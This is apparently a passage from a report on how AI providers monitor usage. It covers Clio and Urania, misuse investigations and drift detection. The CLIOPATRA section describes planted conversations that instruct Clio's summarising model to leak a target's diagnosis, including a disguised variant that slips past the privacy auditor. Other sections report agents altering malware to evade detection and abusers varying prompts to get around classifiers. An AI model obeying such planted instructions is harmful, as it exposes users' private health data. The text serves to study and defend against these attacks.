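A court can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI confirmed that it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since the middle of that month, according to VentureBeat, and some users were angry to learn that chats they had deleted still existed. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API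 traffic, but not customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored text from them to preserve. The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025.

OpenAI's promise to delete within 30 days had always included an exception for legal obligations. Few users probably expected that exception to apply to nearly everyone at once because of a dispute they had no part in.

### How Clio groups conversations

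Providers can learn a good deal about how people use their models without having staff read conversations. The best-documented method is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Suppose the student had uploaded the virus chapter directly to the Claude app and Clio had sampled the conversation.

1. A small Claude model reads the conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic calls each answer a *facet*. The prompt tells the model to leave out names and other identifying details, so the result might be "summarise a textbook chapter on viruses".
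2. Software turns this summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups, each around a central point.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
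5. Another Claude prompt acts as a privacy auditor. It grades each description from 1, which identifies a person or small group, to 5, which identifies nobody. A 3 could narrow the search to a few thousand people, and Clio removes descriptions that score lower.

Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy. An analyst might open "education", then "biology coursework", and find the student's group without seeing any of the conversations in it.

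To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful topics, which the team attributes partly to Claude's evasiveness. Claude both wrote and sorted the test conversations, so real ones may be harder to sort. In a check of 200 real conversations, people judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common mistake was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation, and if any were harmful, the summary tended to focus on those.

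The privacy results also looked good. By the auditor's standard, about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained private information. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final group descriptions scored below 4. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

Group descriptions can still mislead a safety team. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. The prompts also slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so descriptions sometimes overstate it. Anthropic recommends letting the model answer that nothing notable happened, or filtering the conversations with a separate classifier first.

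### The safety version

The version of Clio that Anthropic uses for safety work omits the minimum group sizes and the privacy audit. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* confirms that staff can link its results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised employees can see those results. Tamkin and colleagues report three uses for this version.

The first use is finding coordinated accounts. Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Another group of accounts used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and a third case led to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it caught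 some attempts that a search for matching text would have missed because their wording varied. Investigators still had to open the accounts to learn what they were doing, as they do when they trace named actors.

Anthropic also runs Clio to look for risks it has not anticipated. It did this in October 2024, after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. For the elections, Claude picked out conversations about politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff examined the suspicious groups. Most groups were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed involved ordinary campaign material, which its rules prohibit, rather than the sophisticated disinformation people had feared.

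The third use is checking the classifiers. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample of 500,000 a concern score from 1 to 5, and the team compared the average score in each group with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers were probably flagging too often in groups with many flags but low concern, and missing harm in groups with high concern but few flags.

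| Classifiers fired too often on | Classifiers fired too rarely on |
|---|---|
| Résumés and job applications | Translations of sexually explicit text |
| Programming questions close to security | Requests for an uncensored novel with extreme content (60% flagged) |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes (31% flagged) |

The sample also included unflagged conversations, which avoids one of the problems with studying flags alone. But the concern score is a model's judgement. It had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations, which is good enough to compare groups but doesn't show that each score is right. Across groups, the concern scores and flag rates had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounts for about half the variation in the other. If Claude and the classifiers both fail to recognise a harm, it would not appear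 as a disagreement. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they asked for, since Claude may have refused.

### An attack and an audit

The privacy figures for Clio's research version come from using a model to check finished descriptions for private details, not from attempts to extract them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed into 1,000 public ones. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to learn the diagnosis.

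The attacker plants 49 conversations that mention the known details about the target. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so the target's conversation may land in the same group and bring it up to the minimum size of 50. The planted text contains instructions for the summarising model to include the diagnosis in its description of the group. With Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% from guessing based on the known facts alone. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a matching description named a disease, answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. In a set of 100,000 conversations, with five symptoms known, the share of targets the cautious attacker answered for fell to 2%.

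These main results leave out Clio's privacy auditor. In separate tests, Annamalai and colleagues found that such auditors miss major leaks. Their disguised version of the attack made the description look like an ordinary request for a research paper.

Anthropic's own evidence comes from a 2026 pilot in which three outside research teams each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations. The company gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London descriptions of the conversation groups, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify someone. They failed, according to Anthropic, but linked one conversation group to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per conversation group.

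The audit and the attack tested different things. The Imperial team worked from published results and planted no conversations. Anthropic considers planting impractical because it announces the sampling period only after a study and samples at random from a very large volume of traffic. A rough calculation supports this for a single target. If Clio samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 copies to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 0.1% chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues answer that attackers already send conversations in huge numbers and that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn of a study in advance. Anthropic's defence therefore depends on secrecy about timing and the size of its traffic, neither of which sets a firm limit on what could leak.

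### A guarantee, and what it costs

*Differential privacy* does give a limit. A randomised method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two sets of conversations x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. The limit holds regardless of what an attacker knows or how many conversations they plant.

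*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. The Google Research team behind it includes Kairouz, who later co-wrote the attack on Clio. Urania also starts from embeddings, but finds the centres of its groups with a differentially private form of k-means. It adds random noise to each group's size and skips groups whose noisy size is below a threshold. It then samples conversations from each remaining group, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the group's description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation.

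Liu and colleagues tested Urania against a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics in the Clio copy's ordinary descriptions also appeared in Urania's private ones.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics preserved | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest privacy | 17 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| Strictest privacy | 5 | 8% | About 300 |

The totals add up the separate allowances for grouping, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list. Even the strictest total allows a factor of about 150, and the loosest about 24 million. These are worst-case limits, and real leaks are usually much smaller, but limits this high guarantee little privacy on their own. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so for someone with 20 conversations in the data, the bound on ε is 20 times as large.

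Most of the lost topics disappear because the private grouping step finds fewer usable centres as privacy tightens. A language model chose the surviving descriptions over the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although it gave both kinds very low marks when it scored them separately. Google has since used the method on real traffic in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which applies it to prompts for generating and editing images. Work on better versions continues. *SHIP* (2026) uses Urania as one of its baselines and describes it as a differentially private version of Clio.

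For safety work, the most serious drawback of aggregate analysis is that it can miss rare events. Suppose attackers account for 20 of the ten million conversations in a week. A random sample of 500,000 would include one of the 20 on average, but more than a third of such samples would include none. If one did appear, Clio's research version would drop it or absorb it into a larger group of harmless conversations. The safety version has no minimum group size but can still absorb it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

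Urania has the same difficulty with sampling and grouping. Its differential privacy guarantee also limits, by design, how far any single conversation can change the result, even the one a safety team most needs to see. At the strictest setting, the noise in each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7, so a keyword from three conversations would usually be lost. A new kind of misuse might also have no suitable word on the keyword list.

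| | Clio, research version | Clio, safety version | Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Filtering and minimum group sizes | Restricted staff access | Mathematical limit for each conversation |
| Can lead staff to an account | No | Yes | No |
| A few similar conversations | Dropped | Visible if grouped together | Usually lost |
| One dangerous conversation | Lost | Usually lost | Limited influence by design |

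Urania therefore suits published statistics better than enforcement. An investigator needs to know which account to open, and a private result cannot reveal that.

### Is aggregate analysis still surveillance?

Every one of these methods begins with a machine reading people's private conversations, which is the main reason for the objection that analysis in aggregate is still surveillance. People may write differently if they know that software is summarising and scoring what they say, even if no employee ever reads it. Differential privacy doesn't answer this objection, because it protects the results and not the conversations that the provider has already collected. Cost also no longer does much to limit how closely a provider can watch. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, and at that rate ten million would cost about $4,900.

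Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive, but argue that testing before release cannot anticipate every use of a model, so a provider also needs evidence from real conversations. They consider the analysis justified by Clio's privacy protections and its benefit to society. They published the method to be open with the public and to encourage responsible use of such tools. Clio does not support analysis by geography, and Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups.

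The reply is fairly convincing for the research version, in which staff see only descriptions of large groups. It is weaker for the safety version, which is meant to lead staff to accounts. The protection there consists of access rules that Anthropic wrote and can change. The privacy standard it gave the Imperial auditors also excludes its internal use of the tool. The two versions are connected, too. When a research run finds violations, Anthropic passes the aggregate results to its safety team, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

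People also differ in how easily they can opt out. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements, even from safety runs. People with free Claude accounts can't negotiate such agreements, and the published findings on coordinated abuse and faulty classifiers come from Free and Pro accounts.

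## Tracing new kinds of misuse from flagged accounts

Aggregate analysis can miss the few conversations a safety team most needs to see, so companies also investigate individual accounts. An investigator starts with one suspicious account, looks for others that belong to the same people, and tries to find out what they are doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes dozens of these investigations, one of which began with a block by a biology classifier.

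In May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, so a log of blocks would have recorded a success. Staff kept investigating, partly because the applicants appeared to be civilians but a military research institute was to do the work.

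They found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The researchers' requests ran through a service with zero data retention, which hid their content. But the platform's developers did their own programming through other accounts that lacked that protection. The developers described the researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks, and had built the platform to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

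### From one account to many

Blocks start only some investigations. The table adds three more of Anthropic's cases and one from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| What investigators found | What started the investigation | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Covert access for virus researchers | A classifier block | Anthropic |
| Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Anthropic |
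| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Anthropic |
| An election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Internal detection | Anthropic |
| Pro-Russian articles planted on African news sites | A lead from Meta | OpenAI |

The next step is to find the other accounts, because people who expect a ban rarely rely on one. One operator in Bangladesh who mass-produced false news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Investigators often connect accounts through shared infrastructure. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one Claude account because they shared hosting. Timing is also useful evidence. Those sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. OpenAI noticed that accounts writing on behalf of a Hong Kong consultancy were mostly active during mainland Chinese office hours, and that their users typed the simplified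 characters common on the mainland. Investigators also compare text, for example by searching social media for exact copies of comments that a model wrote, and Clio can help when the wording varies.

All of these links can mislead. Strangers often share a VPN server, which hides a user's location. One account that Anthropic investigated turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In a case about drone software, investigators tied nine accounts to a small group in Russia, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An account may also belong to a victim. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, mixing the campaign's traffic with the key owners' own.

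Matching content can also be weak evidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account that had posted images also used in an earlier Chinese operation. Staff judged that this was not enough to prove a connection. They had better evidence for linking two sets of X accounts. The accounts were opened in late 2025, and the two sets had repeatedly interacted and had quoted the same post within hours.

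Once investigators have the accounts, they read each account's wider history. In one case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for supplier searches, price requests and tender documents, each of which seemed mundane, according to Anthropic. But the same user also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases to a director as a way around European trade controls.

The company then bans the accounts and tells those affected. After a series of data thefts by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and industry partners. Companies also share technical indicators with one another. However, bans often have only a limited effect. The operator of the platform for virus researchers was back within days. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished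 system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for design work but did not shut the system down.

### A refused plan and an edited report

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The six-part plan included amplifying negative comments about her and posing as foreign residents to send complaints to politicians. ChatGPT refused, and the user paused.

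At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi that was already under way. The report covered five of the six parts of the plan ChatGPT had refused to help with, leaving out Inner Mongolia, so the user had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

OpenAI, which links the user to Chinese law enforcement, has not said what first drew its attention to the account. Investigators would have learned of only one plan from the refusal alone, and that plan might never have been carried out. They learned much more from the editing requests, which resembled ordinary office work. The user asked ChatGPT to edit a series of reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covering many targets besides Takaichi.

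The Takaichi report claimed that the campaign had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and about US tariffs. Such an odd phrase is unlikely to have appeared both in a private chat and on newly created accounts by coincidence. In November they found the same memes under a more idiomatic version of the hashtag. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so a search for copies of ChatGPT's output would have missed it.

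Other details connected the user to older operations. One report mentioned a website called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal information. The same words appear in the logo of a site that in 2024 OpenAI linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. An X account that used the Takaichi hashtag in November had spent several days in January insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident whom the user's reports also named as a target.

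Many of the user's larger claims remain unconfirmed, and OpenAI says it cannot prove or disprove all of them. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics. According to one account, operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The claims that OpenAI could check were mostly about public posts, and those tended to be accurate. For example, a report described a fake obituary for a living dissident, and Voice of America had covered such a hoax in 2023. This makes the rest more believable, but an official wrote the reports for superiors, who presumably wanted to read about success.

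OpenAI judged the effect of the Takaichi campaign mainly from public view counts. Videos on YouTube had single-digit views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. These figures may be too low, because the user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. For the wider programme, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments, which is modest for a report to superiors. Public counts are a poor measure of how the harassment affected dissidents, some of whom, according to the reports, became less active or gave up entirely.

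### A think tank full of copied articles

The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that gave an address in Israel. OpenAI traced the posts to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the US, France, Poland and Türkiye.

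ChatGPT's part in the operation was small. The institute's articles and its "sovereignty index", which portrayed Russia favourably, did not come from OpenAI's models, so investigators had to study the website. They checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Another text called Germany's former governing coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, so the word was probably left over from a translation from a Slavic language.

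A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI says it can't determine how they relate to the operators in Russia. A later case suggests this caution was right. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives apparently controlled through an invented person. Its local employees did original research and seem not to have known who they were working for.

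OpenAI judged impact with the Breakout Scale, the Brookings Institution's six-step ranking of how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means the content stayed in a single community on one platform, and Category Four means it reached mainstream media. OpenAI put the institute at the lower end of Category Three because its content appeared on several platforms with some signs of a real audience. Typical posts had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

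The scale measures reach, not persuasion, and chat logs are a poor guide to either. In another Russian case, the logs could show that one prompt produced seven tweets, but not how many people would see each one. OpenAI found six of the tweets online, with views ranging from 57, for a tweet from an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for one from an account with more than 600,000 followers.

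### Espionage carried out through Claude

Investigators can see more of the harm when attackers use a model to carry out the attack. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group it calls GTG-20006. The group used Claude at every stage, from researching targets to sorting stolen data, and had Claude run some of the commands inside victims' systems. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents modified the malware until the software no longer detected it. Anthropic doesn't say what first exposed the group.

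Anthropic used the group's activity to identify more than 20 target organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. The group obtained mail from at least eight organisations. At a government technology authority in North Africa, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

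Some outside evidence supports this account. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. In July 2026, Microsoft also published its own description of one of the group's methods, which targeted guests through hotel WiFi.

The number of organisations "targeted" is a loose measure of harm, since it includes those that appeared only in plans or reconnaissance. Comparing cases by this number could easily rank them in the wrong order. The hacktivist with the stolen keys tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group called GTG-10007 targeted roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes three from which the group obtained data or internal access.

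Estimating how much Claude added is even harder. Anthropic tries to estimate how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but the logs only cover what the group did with Claude, not what it would have done without it. Russian intelligence services stole mail long before language models existed, and Anthropic acknowledges that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. It argues that AI now does work that used to require a team. That is plausible for an individual hacktivist who attacked dozens of organisations, but less clear for a state service that could have hired a team.

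### From cases to trends

Anthropic has also used its investigations to argue that attackers are becoming more dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the actor seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm occurred or could have occurred. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second.

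Chance is unlikely to explain the rise of 22.6 percentage points, because the margin of error would be roughly 7 points either way if each half contained about 416 accounts. The way accounts got into the sample is a more serious problem. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half, and only the detection of the higher-risk group improves. The higher-risk share of the sample would then rise even though the mix of attackers stayed the same.

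| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk attackers banned, of 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Higher-risk attackers banned, of 1,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Higher-risk share of bans | 33% | 56% |

The share rises almost exactly as it did in Anthropic's data, even though the attackers haven't changed. To explain the whole rise, a higher-risk attacker's chance of entering the sample would have to increase about 2.5-fold relative to a low-risk attacker's. A 1.5-fold increase would lift the share to about 43%, explaining around two-fifths of the rise. Better detection therefore probably explains some of the rise, but explaining all of it would take a large improvement in six months.

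After detection, Guru and colleagues filtered the banned accounts again, keeping these 832 because they had enough detail to classify the techniques. An attacker who works inside a victim's network for days leaves more detail than one who asks for a single script. If Anthropic's summaries became more thorough during the year, or if more attackers moved to long sessions with AI agents, the sample would change even if the attackers' aims did not. The score also counts the model's contribution, so a better model could raise the score of an attacker who asked for the same things as before.

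The team's best supporting evidence is a change in what attackers asked for. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and those for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Requests for building tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits the idea that attackers now use Claude more during live intrusions. However, the figures come from the same 832 accounts, so a detector that got better at spotting live intrusions would have produced a similar pattern. A rising share also can't support the team's further claim that more attackers are using AI.

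The next comparison will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to look for the behaviour that this study associated with high risk. The classifiers should now catch more high-risk accounts, and these accounts' share of bans could rise again for that reason alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insurance for AI agents, treats this as a general bias in company disclosures. It warns that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that their criteria may change over time.

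Individual case reports are even weaker evidence of trends, because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Counting the cybercrime cases in successive reports would therefore measure what the company found worth publishing. The reports are much better evidence of what is possible. One well-documented case is enough to show that a single person can attack dozens of organisations with AI, and a safety team can build a detector for that behaviour without knowing how common it is.

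Attackers also use several companies' models, so a decline in misuse at one company may only mean that they have moved to another's model. The user who planned the Takaichi campaign described experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can run on their own computers, where no provider logs their use. A Chinese studio behind a network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies, and a third model to edit images. Adding up different companies' cases may therefore count one operation more than once. Reports from different companies can also share a source. Anthropic, for example, found the Kenyan case through a tip from OpenAI.

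The absence of cases is ambiguous too. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. Strong safeguards may be the reason, and Anthropic did see one group give up on trying to copy Fable and switch to models it considered less protected. But Fable 5 had been available only since June, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

A sweep with fixed rules would show trends more reliably than a collection of notable cases. Anthropic did one for biology, examining 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for both benefit and harm. A threat report would have left out the ordinary ones. If Anthropic repeated the sweep with the same criteria and detection methods, a change in the mix of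 research would be easier to interpret, although the sweep would still miss researchers who had hidden their affiliation.

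## Telling a change in the model from a change in its users

Anthropic could repeat its biology sweep with the same criteria, but daily counts of flags or refusals have no fixed basis for comparison because the model, the filters and the users keep changing. If refusals rise by half in a day, the provider may have released a new model version, retrained a classifier, lowered a threshold or written a new rule. The cause may also be a change in the users, such as a security firm signing up, an outbreak prompting questions about viruses, or abusers trying a new trick.

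*Drift* is a change over time in how a model or guardrail treats the same kind of request, so only changes on the provider's side count as drift. To find them, a provider can replay the same prompts every day, run its old and new filters on the same live requests, and compare rates within groups of users. If only one thing has changed, the results should look roughly like this:

| Cause | Replayed prompts | Old and new filters on the same requests | Rates within user groups |
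|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Refusals change | No difference | Change in most groups |
| New classifier or threshold | Blocks change | Differ | Change in most groups |
| New rule | Change on that topic | Differ if the classifier enforces the rule | Change on that topic |
| Different mix of users | No change | No difference | No change |
| Outside event | No change | No difference | Rise in many groups, on one topic |
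| Adaptation by abusers | No change | No difference | Change in a few accounts |

### Checking that the jump is real

Before looking for a cause, a team should check that the jump is larger than ordinary variation. A *control chart* plots each day's count against limits calculated from a stable period. Take a model that receives 1 million requests a day and refuses 0.05% of them, or 500. If every request independently has the same chance of refusal, the standard deviation of the daily count is

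√(1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.9995) ≈ 22.4

The usual limits are three standard deviations on either side of the average, which here are about 433 and 567. With no change, the count would cross them about one day in 370. A team with separate charts for 20 categories of harm would get a false alarm every two or three weeks.

Real traffic varies more than this because refusals come in clusters. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) traced one unusual result in public conversation logs from 15 models to persistent users who retried requests the model had refused. If every refused user was refused five times, the 500 refusals would come from only 100 people. The standard deviation would rise to 50, and the limits would widen to 350 and 650.

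A decision about one account can have a bigger effect. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to that coding model when suspicious cyber activity in the customer's traffic passes a threshold. The customer's API requests then return an error, so one busy customer could add thousands of errors in an afternoon. OpenAI still uses such thresholds for customers without zero data retention.

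The simple formula works worse as traffic grows. At 100 million requests a day, it sets the limits only 1.3% above and below the average, and an ordinary weekend could easily cross them. It is safer to estimate the spread from past daily counts, compare each day with the same weekday in other weeks, and also chart the number of users who received at least one refusal.

A control chart is also slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the average rose from 500 to 520, the count would take about 50 days to cross the upper limit. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart adds up the excess instead. Each day the team subtracts 510 from the count and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. With an alarm at 112, or five standard deviations, the chart would detect the rise in about 11 days on average. If refusals were independent, there would be less than one false alarm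 a year.

### A different mix of users

A real jump still doesn't mean that the provider treats anyone differently. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of requests from security professionals, who often ask about hacking, and 0.04% of everyone else's. If security users make up 5% of traffic, the overall flag rate is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.04% = 0.088%

If their share grows to 10%, the rate becomes

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.04% = 0.136%

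On 1 million requests a day, flags rise from 880 to 1,360, although the classifier flags each group at the same rate as before. To remove this effect, a team can apply the new flag rates to the old mix of users, as in the final column of this table.

| Situation | Flag rate, security users | Flag rate, others | Security share of traffic | Overall flag rate | Rate at the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
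| Before | 1% | 0.04% | 5% | 0.088% | 0.088% |
| More security users | 1% | 0.04% | 10% | 0.136% | 0.088% |
| More security users and a stricter classifier | 1.5% | 0.06% | 10% | 0.204% | 0.132% |
| More security users and a looser classifier | 0.8% | 0.032% | 10% | 0.109% | 0.070% |

With the looser classifier, each group's flag rate falls by a fifth, but the overall rate rises by almost a quarter. Someone who saw only the overall rate would probably conclude that the provider had become stricter.

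The calculation depends on sensible groups. A provider that sees only business accounts may not know who the security users are, so it may have to group traffic by product, type of account or time since sign-up. It can also restrict the comparison to accounts active both before and after the jump, which removes the effect of new accounts.

Refusals may be the reason some people stop using the model. Kireyev compared users whose requests a model refused with users whose nearly identical requests the same model answered. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and conversation log that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. The study didn't follow users beyond the conversation, but some of them may well leave for good. If the stricter classifier in the table drove away enough security users to reduce their share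 to 2%, the overall flag rate would be 0.089%, almost the same as before, and the chart wouldn't show that the classifier was flagging both groups 50% more often.

A group's rate can also change because its members behave differently. An outside event usually brings similar questions from many unrelated accounts at about the same time, and the questions often fade with the news. Adaptation by abusers is harder to recognise. A few accounts may trigger a burst of flags while trying many variations of a prompt, then trigger fewer once a variation works. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A fall in flags could therefore mean that abusers have left or that they have learned to avoid the classifier. The team would have to read unflagged conversations to find out which.

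### Replaying the same prompts

Replaying a fixed set of prompts removes users from the comparison. Researchers started doing this soon after ChatGPT appeared. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and others monthly.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responded to the same 100 sensitive questions, which the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, too large a change to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%, which could be chance. GPT-4's responses also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, and some refusals became a one-line apology. A search for the wording of the March refusals might have missed the June ones.

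The public argument was mostly about another result, a steep fall in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers, which many people took as proof that the model had got worse. A critical response, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only primes. Its own test with 500 non-primes suggested that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "not prime". The revised study uses equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still reports a fall from 84% to 51%. But the critics' test left out non-primes with small factors, which are easier to recognise, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

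They argued more broadly that further training can change what a model does without changing what it is able to do. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The software developer Simon Willison suspected that users were simply noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. His bigger complaint, in Willison (2023), *20th July 2023*, was that OpenAI published no release notes. These criticisms don't undermine the finding on refusals, since a refusal rate measures behaviour and not ability.

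The more recent *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that prompts models every two weeks to repeat fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic has at most about ten pages, so the rise may reflect only four pages. But because the prompts were fixed, news about Gaza couldn't have changed them. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation classifier showed no such rise, which suggests that GPT-4.1 itself changed.

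Refusals of abortion-related pages rose a week or two later. To check the increase, Dai and colleagues ran some of the prompts another 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the regular runs. A single run can easily miss a refusal that happens three times out of four. Dai and colleagues concluded that abortion-related refusals probably had increased, but they could only speculate about whether a Texas bill then in the news was connected.

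### What a good replay needs

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, gives a simple measure of drift between two versions:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

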